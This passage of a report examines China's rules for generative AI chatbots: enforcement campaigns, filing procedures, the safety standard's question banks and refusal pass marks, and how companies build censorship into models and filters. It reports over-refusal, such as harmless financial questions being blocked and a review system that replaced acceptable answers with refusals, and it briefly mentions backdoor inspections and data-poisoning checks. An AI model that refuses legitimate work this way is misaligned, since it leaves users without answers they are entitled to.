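Under Article 21, regulators first apply other laws, including those on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. If those laws don't cover a violation, regulators can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or set a deadline for fixing the problem. They can suspend the service if the company refuses to make corrections or the case is serious. The police handle violations of public security, and crimes go to court.

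The CAC removed the draft's fines of up to 100,000 yuan, but this made little difference to large companies. The maximum fine was about what Baidu charged for 1,700 monthly subscriptions to ERNIE 4.0. *Full steam ahead*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, points out that regulators can still impose fines under other legislation, and DiDi's billion-dollar penalty shows how large these can be. Suspension would probably worry a chatbot company more than a fine, since its users could move to a rival the same day.

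Vague wording in the Measures can help a company where they require "effective measures", because regulators have room to accept a reasonable effort. Article 3 also commits regulators to "tolerant and cautious" supervision. But vague wording in the list of banned content works against the company. If its lawyers see a one-in-a-thousand chance that regulators would object to an answer about a disputed land sale, the company could lose the whole service over an answer that earns it almost nothing. Declining to answer may annoy the user, but the Measures contain no penalty for refusing too much.

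This adds to the reasons Liu and colleagues give for expecting companies to censor more than the state's own censors do. Competition limits how far a company can go, because a chatbot that refused every question about history or business would lose its users to Doubao or DeepSeek. But all the companies face the same regulator, so they feel less competitive pressure on topics that every rival avoids.

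### What later laws and guidance added

The legislature has since amended the Cybersecurity Law, one of the laws that Article 21 refers to. The new version took effect in January 2026 and mentions AI for the first time. In *AI Safety in China #23*, the Beijing organisation Concordia AI says the revision mainly signals the government's priorities and places no new binding duties on AI developers. It also sees the revision as part of a wider strategy of adding AI provisions to existing laws instead of passing a separate AI law.

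More importantly, the amendment raised the maximum fine for an operator that fails to deal with banned content from 500,000 to 10 million yuan. The higher limit applies to cases with especially serious consequences. Sun and Zeng trace part of a chatbot provider's duties under Article 9 to the Cybersecurity Law, so the higher fines can probably apply to chatbot providers too.

The Measures barely cover what happens when a chatbot harms a particular person, for example by inventing a criminal record for them. The Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, addressed this in guidance of 7 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026), a provider can be liable if it learns from a notice that its system has produced content infringing someone's rights and fails to act in time. Users can be liable if they deliberately prompt a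 system to produce such content. A person who faces serious and irreversible harm, for example from a fake sexual video, can ask a court for an injunction.

A provider that promptly deletes infringing content after a notice can avoid paying compensation. Yicai Global's *China's Supreme People's Court Issues First Rules for AI Adjudication* (2026) describes this as a version of the "safe harbour" that protects internet platforms. Si Yanli, a deputy director of the court's research office, explained that a provider can hardly foresee what users will type and cannot review every result.

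Si's reasoning fits awkwardly with Article 9, which makes the provider responsible as a producer, but both rules can stand because they apply to different disputes. Judges use the guidance to decide when a provider must compensate someone whose rights it has infringed. The guidance does not limit the CAC's power over content that harms the nation's image, where no prior notice is needed. A chatbot company therefore has some protection against private lawsuits but less certainty in dealing with the regulator.

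The government also publishes voluntary guidance. TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, issued an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. In the first version, it warned that AI-generated content could threaten "ideological security" as well as people's lives and property. The CAC guided the work on version 2.0, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that this version was not binding but might show which technical standards, and possibly regulations, would come next. Version 3.0 was out by September 2026, when Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026) covered it. The newsletter Geopolitechs argues in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* that the yearly updates let the CAC keep its influence without rushing out new binding rules.

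### How the authorities enforce the rules

The CAC does much of its visible enforcement in campaigns that last a few months. On 30 April 2025, it began a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI. According to Wininger's *China Launches Special Campaign*, the campaign had two phases, the first of which targeted illegal AI applications, missing labels and weak detection by platforms. Digital Policy Alert's *Central Cyberspace Affairs Office reports first phase results* (2025) reports that by 20 June regulators had removed more than 3,500 AI products, 960,000 pieces of illegal information and 3,700 accounts.

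Much of this enforcement probably happened in Shanghai. TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) reported on 12 June that the city had removed about 2,700 AI agents and more than 820,000 posts. Its regulator was looking for, among other things, tools that digitally undress people, unauthorised copies of faces and voices, and unregistered AI services. If the CAC counted in the same way, Shanghai accounted for about 85% of the posts in the national total. Large platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Bilibili are based there, so the national figure may depend heavily on where the big companies are and how active their local regulator is.

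Companies also changed their systems during the campaign. Xiaohongshu fine-tuned its models to reduce risks, Alibaba's Tongyi platform improved its data management, and ByteDance's video app Douyin ran simulated attacks to find weaknesses. The CAC supplied these examples and published no measurements from before and after, so it is hard to know how much difference the changes made.

A second campaign, lasting four months, began in April 2026. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) listed disinformation, harm to minors and distortions of classic literature among the campaign's targets. The CAC also planned to check whether large models were properly registered and how their providers carried out safety reviews. It reported on the first phase in July (Xinhua, *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作*, 2026) and gave further totals in September (Xinhua,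 *China cracks down on AI misuse*, 2026).

| Removed or penalised | June 2025 | July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI products, websites or apps | over 3,500 | over 14,000 | over 2,400 |
| Pieces of content | over 960,000 | over 6 million | over 5.61 million |
| Accounts | over 3,700 | over 26,000 | over 49,000 |

The September figure for content is lower than the July one, so it apparently covers only the second phase. The 2026 campaign was clearly larger than the 2025 one, but the categories changed between reports, and a crude face-swapping tool counts as much as a major chatbot. The totals also don't separate political content from pornography or fraud, so they can't show how often regulators acted against a chatbot for what it wrote about politics.

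The July report gives more informative examples. Zhipu built a review model for several kinds of material, including conversations in which the user's aim changes after a few harmless messages. Alibaba improved its keyword blocking and its matching of new material against known violations. MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, blocked attempts to write viruses and phishing software. DeepSeek added checks for unusual data when it collects and prepares training text, to stop people from secretly manipulating the model by planting bad samples. Regulators in Zhejiang province had providers improve how their systems interpret meaning and run frequent regression tests, which repeat old test questions after a change to check whether the answers have got worse.

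In the September report, the CAC said that Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Baidu's Wenxin Yiyan had all tightened their review of training data and output. Neither 2026 report names a chatbot company that was fined. The penalties in the September report were against social media accounts that impersonated public figures, and against sites hosting AI agents with sexual content or other material harmful to minors. Prosecutors have also brought a criminal case over the companion app Alien Chat.

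The rules can be strong even though no fines have been reported. The CAC does not have to publicise every penalty, and regulators can often get companies to comply earlier and more quietly than by fining them. Guangdong's regulator, for instance, summoned companies for talks and sent inspectors to their premises. A provider that wants approval for its next model has a strong reason to comply.

Individuals face penalties too. In August 2026 the police publicised 14 cases of online rumours about businesses. Several of the cases involved AI. Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) reported that a man in Henan province used AI to make a video of a car crash that never happened and posted it on Douyin. Another man falsely claimed that a company's genuine video was AI-generated. Most of those involved received administrative penalties,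 and one faced criminal charges.

### Censorship, consumer protection and industrial policy

Researchers who see the rules as censorship point to what the state means by safety. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translated a draft Chinese standard on training data under the title *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*. CSET notes that the draft's idea of safety includes preventing disinformation and physical harm, but also censoring criticism of Communist Party rule and unflattering portrayals of China. MERICS calls the CAC's officials "censors" in the title of its analysis and describes the rules as part of an effort to shape society through algorithms.

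The government gives a different account of its aims in an official question-and-answer document, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, which says that generative AI has created opportunities for the economy and society but also false information, privacy violations, security problems and bias. It quotes Xi Jinping, the Party's leader, on the need to build an environment for innovation while guarding against risk. *China Unveils Final Version of Generative AI Rules* (Bloomberg, 2023) also points to an economic motive, linking the softer final text to China's wish to compete for leadership in AI. The Chinese legal scholar Wang Liming has argued that falling behind technologically is the greatest danger.

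There is good evidence that the rules protect consumers. OECD's *35 AI Chat Apps, Including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi* (2025) reports that in May 2025 a national cybersecurity centre accused 35 apps, including Kimi and Zhipu's chatbot, of illegally collecting personal data. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025) lists sellers who used AI to impersonate public figures in live broadcasts among the CAC's targets at the end of that year. Such enforcement benefits people who lose money to these impersonators, regardless of their views on the Party.

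However, the published cases overrepresent fraud and sexual deepfakes. The CAC has good reason to publicize its action against these, which is likely to be popular, while a company that trains its chatbot to avoid a political subject before launch leaves no case to report. The drafting history is better evidence of the state's priorities. When companies objected in 2023, the CAC dropped the requirement that output be true and exempted research, but it kept the bans on subversion and separatism and added one on harming the nation's image. It was willing to tolerate chatbots' mistakes to help the industry grow, but much less willing to tolerate political criticism.

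## How is a service tested and approved before launch?

A company that wants to open a chatbot to the public in mainland China normally has to get it onto a government register first. If the company runs its own model, or has adapted somebody else's, it goes through filing (*bei'an*). It assesses the model's safety itself, and then the provincial office of the CAC and the CAC's headquarters each review its documents and test the model. If the company's app only calls a model already on file, it goes through registration (*dengji*), a lighter procedure that local offices handle.

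Both procedures apply to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the category in Article 17 of the Interim Measures. That article mentions only a security assessment and the filing of algorithms. A separate safety standard contains most of the practical detail, including how many test questions a company needs and how many the model may get wrong.

### Who files and who registers

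Whether a company has to file or only register depends mainly on whether it has changed the model. An online travel agency that passes its customers' questions to Alibaba's Qwen and shows them the replies only has to register. If it trains Qwen further on its own brochures and offers the result to the public, it has to file, even though Alibaba has already filed the original. *生成式人工智能服务合规备案指南* (2026), a compliance guide for Chinese companies, lists this among the points that companies often get wrong. A beta version open to anyone also needs approval because the rules make no exception for tests, though some companies assume that a public beta doesn't count as a launch.

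A company that registers submits a form, proof that it uses a filed model, its user agreement, its safety procedures, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It does not have to submit a safety assessment report, but the provincial office still tests the service before giving it a number.

Algorithm filing is a third procedure, which companies easily confuse with service filing. It comes from the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms and the 2022 rules on deep synthesis. A company files on a CAC website by uploading a signed commitment, a statement of who is responsible for the algorithm's safety, a self-assessment and a public description of how the algorithm works. *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide from the Guangzhou city government, gives a deadline of ten working days after the service starts, so this step can follow the launch. Service filing must be completed before launch,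 and regulators test the model's answers as part of it. Some companies complete only the algorithm filing and wrongly believe they have finished.

### Taking an adapted model through filing

A company in Guangzhou that wants to launch a chatbot to answer questions about the city and its news might download an open-weight model, train it further on local newspapers and guidebooks, and run it on rented servers. Because the further training changes the model, the company has to file.

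The Guangzhou company first decides which model to download. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), the first version of the safety standard, allowed providers to build on another company's model only if that model was on file. The 2025 version drops this condition. The compliance guide, written after the new version took effect, still lists building on an unfiled foreign model as a common error and advises companies to prefer a filed one. The company therefore picks a Chinese model already on the register.

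The guide allows about five months for preparation. The company spends the first month cleaning its data and writing questions that the model should refuse. Over the next two months, it trains the model, measures its performance and tests whether it refuses when it should. In the last two months, it adds filters to make up for the model's weaknesses, adjusts the model again and tries it out internally.

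Meanwhile, it contacts the provincial office, which supplies the forms and may assign someone to help. The company has to prepare six main documents:

- an application form, covering the model's purpose, training text, computing resources and safety measures
- a safety assessment report
- the agreement that users accept
- the rules for the people who label or rate training examples
- the list of blocked keywords
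- the set of test questions

The safety report takes the most work. The company can write it alone or hire an outside assessor. Under the 2024 document, the report had to mark each requirement as met, not met or not applicable, with evidence attached. Missing a requirement did not automatically end the application, since a company could show that another measure worked equally well or explain how it would fix the problem. At least three responsible people had to sign an in-house report: the company's legal representative, the head of the safety assessment and the person in charge of checking its legality. One person could fill two of these roles.

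The company then delivers stamped paper copies to the provincial office, along with accounts for testing the chatbot. Under the Guangzhou guide, some accounts have the company's extra content filters switched on and others have them switched off, so regulators can see whether the model gives acceptable answers by itself or relies mainly on the filters.

The provincial office checks the documents and runs its own tests. If it finds problems, the company revises its documents or its model and submits them again. Once the office is satisfied, it sends the case to the CAC, where experts review the material more closely and test the model a second time. The CAC also consults other authorities, including the industry ministry and the police. A company that passes gets a filing number, and the CAC adds the service to its public list. If the company fails the CAC's review, it has to start the filing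 again, according to the Guangzhou guide.

The official reviews take additional time beyond the five months, and how much depends partly on how often the company has to resubmit. In 2023, Baidu waited five and a half months between showing Wenxin Yiyan and opening it to everyone. Regulators were still writing the rules for most of that time, so Baidu's wait is a poor estimate of how long approval takes now.

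Applicants may also find it hard to learn why they failed. One Chinese AI company told the *Financial Times* that its model failed the first round of testing for unclear reasons and passed after some guesswork and changes (Euronews, 2024). Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes the *Financial Times*, whose reporters learned from people involved in the reviews that officials asked each model long series of questions, many on politically sensitive subjects. The companies under review included ByteDance, Alibaba and Moonshot. Companies can prepare for the published standard, but they don't know exactly what officials will ask.

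After approval, the company has to display its filing number, keep its keyword list and questions up to date, and reassess the model after an important upgrade. If it makes a major change to the service without updating its filing, regulators may treat the filing as false.

### How the register has grown

*Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025) gives the Cyberspace Administration of China's (CAC) count of filed services for three dates in 2023 and 2024. MLex's *China's generative AI services see surge in filings, registration in 2024* (2025) gives the number registered by the end of 2024, and its *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives both numbers for the end of 2025. The latest totals are in the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

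| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | – |
| August 2024 | 188 | – |
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Wenxin Yiyan and DeepSeek were among the 346 services on the filing list at the end of March 2025, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025).

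The CAC added 497 filed services in the first ten months of 2026, up from 446 in all of 2025. New registrations grew faster, from 330 to 520 over the same periods, and overtook filings. In September and October 2026 alone, there were 224 registrations and 133 filings. Apparently, more and more newcomers are building on a model that another company has already taken through the tests.

These totals count services rather than distinct Chinese language models, so two companies that adapt the same open-weight model and launch separate chatbots can each have an entry. Very different products also get one entry each, such as Wenxin Yiyan and a customer-service assistant from Tesla. Tesla's assistant was among the first products of foreign companies to pass, together with assistants from Mercedes-Benz and Volvo.

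The register also leaves out a lot of AI use. Companies don't have to file models they use only internally or services that can't influence public opinion, and some companies ignore the rules. During the 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI, regulators in Jiangsu province found 50 websites and 42 apps that offered generative AI without having filed or registered, and gave them a deadline to do so.

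The totals are cumulative, so they don't show how many services are still running. They also omit failed, withdrawn and pending applications. Without those numbers, nobody can calculate the pass rate, and the register could grow whether the tests are easy or difficult.

Local governments also pay companies to file, and the compliance guide lists dozens of such schemes. Beijing's economic development zone pays a company 1 million yuan (about US$140,000) for a newly filed model, and Hangzhou pays up to 500,000 yuan towards the cost of testing. Xuhui, a district of Shanghai, offers up to 5 million yuan in total to a company that completes filings or registrations. Some of the register's growth may therefore come from companies that file mainly for the money or the official approval, rather than because they expect many users.

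### What the safety standard covers

TC260 published the first version of the safety standard on 29 February 2024 as technical document TC260-003. The national standard that followed, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. Its full English text is in the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The "T" in "GB/T" means that the standard is recommended, not compulsory, but applicants can hardly ignore it because companies use it for the safety assessment that filing requires.

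Baidu and Alibaba helped to draft both versions, alongside universities and state bodies such as a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. DeepSeek joined them for the second. Some of the companies that have to pass the tests therefore helped to design them.

The standard lists 31 risks, in five groups:

- eight violations of core socialist values, which closely follow the list of banned content in Article 4 of the Interim Measures
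- nine kinds of discrimination, such as by ethnicity, sex or health
- five commercial violations, including copyright infringement and the disclosure of trade secrets
- seven violations of other people's rights, including defamation and invasion of privacy
- two failings that matter in sensitive services such as medical information, namely answers that are badly wrong and answers that are no help to the user

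Only three of the standard's 31 risks are plainly political: inciting subversion, endangering national security or harming the nation's image, and inciting separatism or undermining unity. Regulators in other countries would recognise most of the others. The standard defines the three political risks no more precisely than the Interim Measures do, and it leaves the company to write its own instructions for recognising each risk.

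The first set of limits concerns training data. Before collecting text from a source, such as a website or a published dataset, the company checks a random sample. If more than 5% of the sample contains illegal or "unhealthy" information, which here means mainly the first 29 risks, the company may not collect from that source. It checks again after collection and applies the same limit. If 6% of the pages on a foreign news site have banned content, for example, the company can't use the other 94% either. Even when a site passes, the company has to filter out any pages with banned content.

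The company then checks the filtered collection. People examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be free of the listed problems. Software examines at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must pass. A model can meet these limits and still be trained on a large amount of banned material. Baidu trained ERNIE 5.5 Flash on 33.5 trillion tokens, and 2% of that would be 670 billion, more than the entire training set of ERNIE 3.0.

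Each company also needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which it should update every week. The library must include at least 200 keywords for each of the eight risks under core socialist values and 100 for each kind of discrimination. Those minimums add up to 2,500, so the company chooses most of the keywords itself. According to the compliance guide, some stricter provinces expect more than 10,000.

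### The question banks and the pass marks

The standard describes three question banks, which the company writes itself and should update at least once a month. The largest has at least 2,000 questions and tests whether the model's answers contain any of the 31 risks. It needs at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and 20 for each of the others. A second bank has at least 500 questions that the model must refuse, and a third has at least 500 that it must answer.

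Assessors draw random samples from these banks and apply the following pass marks:

| Test | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to the main bank, judged by people | 1,000 questions | at least 90% acceptable |
| Answers to the main bank, judged by software | 1,000 questions | at least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model must refuse | 300 questions | at least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must answer | 300 questions | at most 5% refused |

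An answer to a question in the main bank is acceptable if it contains none of the 31 risks. The 90% mark applies to the model's output before any other program changes it, so a company whose model often writes banned text can't reach the mark by adding a strict filter. It has to change the model's behaviour.

When assessors check a sample of 1,000 answers, chance has a small effect on the result. If 92% of all the answers a model could give are acceptable, the sample will contain 920 acceptable answers on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.92 × 0.08), or about 8.6 answers. The pass mark of 900 is more than two standard deviations below that average, so the model passes about 99 times in 100. A model with a true rate of 88% averages 880 acceptable answers, with a standard deviation of about 10.3, and passes only about 3 times in 100. At a true rate of exactly 90%, the chance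 of passing is roughly even.

The refusal tests are less precise because they use only 300 questions each. A model passes the first test if it refuses at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, which means answering no more than 15. A model with a true refusal rate of 93% would still pass about one time in ten.

The choice of questions therefore affects the score more than luck does. In the smallest bank the standard allows, only 400 of the 2,000 questions have to be about core socialist values, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about 200 of them. A model could give unacceptable answers to half of these and still score 90% if it made no other mistakes. A company could also raise its model's score just by writing easier questions.

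The regulators' own tests make such tricks risky, and companies appear to prepare far more questions than the standard requires. Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether their models gave safe answers. They also had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. These ranges are 10 to 35 times and 10 to 20 times the standard's minimums, respectively. The figures come from unnamed people familiar with the matter, and practice may have changed since 2024.

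### Why a model can't pass by refusing everything

To pass, a model has to distinguish between questions it should refuse and questions it must answer. A chatbot that answered every question with an apology would do extremely well on the main bank, because none of its answers would contain subversion or libel. It would also refuse all 300 of the questions it is supposed to refuse. But it would fail the third test by refusing all 300 of the questions it must answer, when the limit is 15. Refusing a fixed share of questions at random wouldn't work either, because that share would have to be at least 95% for one test and at most 5% for the other.

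The questions a service must answer have to cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and "heroic martyrs" (people the state honours for dying for the country). They must also cover gender, age, occupation and health. There must be at least 20 questions on each subject. A chatbot that declined to discuss Chinese politics or history at all would therefore have trouble passing, even though the Interim Measures contain no penalty for refusing too much.

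However, this protection against excessive refusal is fairly weak. Companies choose the questions, and "What are the duties of the National People's Congress?" counts as a question about China's political system, as would one about jailed lawyers. Neither version of the standard defines a refusal, so a response that recites the official position or addresses a slightly different question might well count as an answer. A company can probably pass by having its model answer routine questions about politics, give the official account on more delicate ones and decline the most sensitive ones.

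The requirement is looser still for a model with a narrow purpose. The maker of a medical chatbot may leave Chinese history out of the questions the model must answer, but then has to include it in the questions the model must refuse. Such a chatbot may refuse a question about the Cultural Revolution mainly because the company classified it as a medical product.

The standard requires a provider to refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously try to draw out illegal content, and to answer all others. A model that followed this literally would rarely refuse. Whether companies follow it in practice has to be measured.

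### What changed between 2024 and 2025

The 2025 standard keeps the question bank sizes and pass marks from the 2024 document, which had all the pass marks in its main text. The 90% mark for acceptable answers is still in the main text, but the 95% and 5% marks for refusals have moved to an appendix labelled "for reference". Assessors will probably keep using the refusal marks, since the appendix describes how to carry out the assessment, but a company may have a little more room to argue for another method.

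The Standardization Administration also left out several stricter or more specific rules. In 2024 a provider had to act, for instance by suspending the service, when a user entered banned material three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 text lets each company set and announce its own threshold. It no longer requires companies to check the supply of chips, guide the model towards "positive" content or have three people sign the report. It also omits a sentence that barred companies from training on any information the authorities had blocked.

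The 2024 document also gave advice unrelated to censorship. It urged providers to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in making biological or chemical weapons. The 2025 standard does not repeat this advice.

Other parts became more demanding. Companies now have to inspect their models regularly for backdoors, which are hidden weaknesses that make a model misbehave when it receives a particular signal. The question banks must cover every language the service supports and every kind of content it generates. New rules also apply to models that run on a phone or another device, where the company can't watch each conversation from its own servers. The device has to check the model's output, keep a log and download new keyword lists when it connects to the internet. According to the CAC's notice, three such services for phones were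 among those filed in September and October 2026.

### Is filing a licence in all but name?

In Chinese law, filing ordinarily means putting something on record with the authorities, while a licence is permission to do what would otherwise be forbidden. China's Administrative Licensing Law does not let ministries or agencies create licences through their own rules, such as the Interim Measures, so the government has a legal reason to call the procedure a filing. The CAC describes it mildly, writing that providers of influential services "may" complete filing or registration through their local office.

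In practice, filing looks much more like applying for a licence. Officials test the product and can reject it, and the company must wait for their decision before launching. The compliance guide calls filing a key link between research and "market access", and a duty that providers must fulfil in advance.

Companies that skip the safety assessment can lose access to users. In Zhejiang, a video face-swapping app disappeared from the app stores after regulators found that its operator had not done an assessment. In 2025, the Shanghai office opened penalty cases against three websites that had restored their generative AI features without an assessment after regulators ordered them to take the features down. It was the first time the office had applied the Interim Measures in this way.

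App stores had begun to screen generative AI apps before the Measures took effect. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, by Xie and Zhao (2023) of the law firm Han Kun, reports that on 31 July 2023 one leading store removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT. The store's operator told developers that their apps lacked the permits required in China.

On this evidence, filing is in effect a licence for any company that wants to offer its own chatbot to the Chinese public, although the law doesn't call it one. Applicants therefore lack the protections of the licensing law, which sets time limits for official decisions and requires written reasons when an agency refuses an application. The company that had to guess why its model had failed would have benefited from both. Registration is less like a licence, since the model behind the app has already passed the main tests, but it is also legally required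 if the app could influence public opinion.

### Does approval slow Chinese companies down?

In July 2024 Axios argued that China's demand for political control holds back its AI companies, and might do so more than American limits on chip exports. Companies have to search their training data for sensitive material, which takes time. Engineers and computers that work on political restrictions aren't available for making the model faster or more useful. And because a model's output is partly random, this work can't guarantee that the model will never produce something forbidden.

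Five months of preparation is a long time in an industry where Baidu released ERNIE 4.5 and new versions of it within about six weeks. The burden probably falls hardest on small companies, since a start-up needs the same minimum of 10,000 keywords and 3,000 test questions as ByteDance. Registration is easier for them, but it makes them depend on a larger company's model.

But the results since 2024 show that political testing has not stopped Chinese companies from building competitive models. DeepSeek released R1 half a year after the Axios article, and in July 2026 Moonshot, one of the companies that officials had been testing, took first place for front-end programming on Arena with Kimi K3. The register grew from 188 services to 1,245 in a little over two years. Chinese companies might have done even better without the tests, and the register's growth doesn't show how long each applicant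 waited.

The design of the system helps explain this. Laboratories can develop and test models without approval because only public services have to file. Once a company has built its question banks and filters, it can reuse much of the work for the next model. Fixed pass marks also give engineers a specific target, which is easier to work with than a general duty to uphold core socialist values. Local payments cover part of the cost, though 500,000 yuan would make little difference to a company that trains large models from scratch.

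Companies may also not follow every requirement closely. CSET, which translated the 2025 standard, doubts that regulators can enforce its stricter measures, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. CSET's example of where the standard adds detail is the handling of personal information and copyrighted works in training data. Few outsiders could tell whether a company had complied with those rules. Regulators can check a chatbot's political answers much more easily, by asking it questions, so companies are less able to neglect those requirements.

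The evidence on how much the approval process burdens companies is weak on both sides. The case for a serious slowdown depends largely on anonymous accounts from 2024, and the case against it depends on the success of a few leading companies, which can afford large compliance teams. Start-ups that gave up before filing would be the best evidence of harm, but they don't appear on the register. The process most likely delays a company's first public chatbot by some months and is less of a burden for each later version.

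## How do companies make a model follow the content rules?

Companies train some restrictions into the model and build others into the service around it. The safety standard pushes them to do both, because a company can't pass its tests with filters alone but must also keep a keyword library. Training makes forbidden answers less common but doesn't eliminate them. Filters catch some of the rest, but they also block harmless text.

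### Choosing the training text

A company can start by leaving unwanted material out of pretraining. The CAC said in its report on the 2025 campaign, quoted by Pan and Xu, that the AI company Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and set strict rules for collecting web pages. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) uses the term "censorship bias" for the effect of training on text that has already passed through state censorship. A model with this bias may be less likely to express views that censors routinely remove.

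When a company rejects a website as a source of training text, the model also loses that site's articles on subjects such as medicine or football. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) adds that nobody can remove every objectionable passage from so much text, and that a model can invent objectionable statements anyway. It is also hard to tell from an answer whether the model lacks information because of censorship or for some other reason.

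### Training on approved answers

After pretraining, a company can teach the model what to do with sensitive questions. Alibaba described its methods in an April 2025 report with a Chinese standards institute, summarised in Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. Alibaba tailors the example answers to Chinese regulations and culture, gives detailed rulebooks to the people who label them, and logs their work. It also uses a model to judge answers against written principles, including safety, relevance and "positivity". Before release, Alibaba tests the model with simulated attacks in several languages, some spread over several messages.

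This kind of training can work with very few examples. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 worked answers plus up to 30 censored answers about Taiwan. With 30 censored answers, the model gave censored replies to 95.5% of 200 new questions about Taiwan. With ten, it did so for 82%, or 98.5% when all ten used the same refusal sentence. The model's scores in mathematics and science changed little.

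Limiting the restriction to Taiwan was harder than creating it. As the researchers added more Taiwan examples, the model censored other political subjects more often too. It also began to answer some science questions without first working through them. A company that wants its model to avoid one subject may therefore make it avoid others as well.

This training makes models produce stock refusals and official phrases, though not every time. Ablove and colleagues asked Qwen five times why Qin Gang, China's former foreign minister, was dismissed. One answer denied that he was dismissed and called the change a normal rotation of officials. The other four cited the official announcement and reports of an affair. A regulator who saw one of those four might object, which helps explain why companies don't rely on training alone.

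### Instructions and prepared answers

The operator's hidden instructions are the easiest restriction to change, because a company can add a subject to them on the day of an event without retraining the model. The model may fail to follow them, however, and users can't tell whether a refusal comes from an instruction or from training. Outside developers who build on Qwen write their own instructions. Qwen Cloud's *Content moderation, input/output guardrails, and responsible AI practices across all modalities* lists these among the texts that the service screens automatically, along with the user's messages and the earlier conversation.

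Alibaba also keeps a library of approved answers to common questions. When a user's question matches one of these, the service uses the approved answer instead of generating one. Staff have to write these answers and keep them current, but the company knows exactly what the user will read. Repeated wording is weak evidence that a service uses such a library. Ablove and colleagues, for example, received the same English refusal from DeepSeek 36 times but attributed it to the model's training.

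### Checking the question

Ablove and colleagues recorded the data passing between five Chinese services and their own browser, which let them see where each service blocks a conversation. With three experts on Chinese censorship, they wrote 80 potentially sensitive questions. In March 2025, they asked each service every question five times in English, in simplified Chinese and in traditional Chinese, with web search on. The Baidu service they tested was Baidu-Chat, which is separate from Wenxin Yiyan.

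| Service | Questions blocked at least once, out of 240 | Stage with the most blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 | Answer (79% of blocks) |
| Kimi | 117 | Answer (53%) |
| DeepSeek | 88 | Answer (62%) |
| Qwen | 62 | Question (74%) |
| Doubao | 14 | Question (89%) |

The table counts only blocks by the surrounding software. Doubao's low figure doesn't mean that it answered the other 226 questions fully or accurately.

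When Qwen, DeepSeek, Doubao or Kimi blocked a question before answering, it did so all five times. All four blocked the Chinese versions of "What does 'May 35th' mean?" "May 35th" refers to 4 June 1989, the date of the Tiananmen crackdown. Checking the question first is fast and takes little computing power, and the service doesn't have to generate an answer that it will then discard.

But a name or phrase can trigger a filter in a harmless request. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked models about company reports. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about the liquor company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Mentions of the Hong Kong protests also caused refusals, even in reports from companies outside China. The eight models from Chinese providers refused only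 18 of 23,736 attempts, but no other model in the test refused anything.

DeepSeek tries to reduce such errors by using keywords only as a first step. Its report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the service compares each question with a keyword list after the model has replied. If a keyword matches, the service sends the question and answer to another model, DeepSeek-V3, with eleven rules for judging them. One rule requires answers to comply with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations". Others cover discrimination, crime, false medical advice and instructions for getting past network restrictions. V3 identifies any rule that the answer breaks, and the service uses this result to decide whether to withdraw the exchange.

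DeepSeek tested the review system on 1,120 questions, half in Chinese and half in English. The system reduced R1's unsafe answers from 25.2% to 8.5% but raised refusals from 5.6% to 27.3%, so the share of safe, useful answers fell from 69.2% to 64.2%. If the system only turned answers into refusals, nearly a quarter of the added refusals replaced acceptable answers. The questions concerned discrimination, crime, harm and ethics, so the error rate for political questions could be quite different.

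### Text that appears and then vanishes

Chatbots usually display an answer as they write it, so a service has to check unfinished text. Alibaba Cloud's *Solution for stream-based content moderation of large model outputs* describes two methods for developers. The software can wait for a set number of characters and check them as a batch, or it can use a sliding window, which moves along the text so that successive checks overlap. The overlap helps catch forbidden phrases that would otherwise be split between two batches.

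Alibaba's software checks each piece of an answer before the user sees it. This can delay the answer, and a short piece may give the filter too little context. A service that displays the text first and checks it afterwards responds faster but may have to remove text the user has already read.

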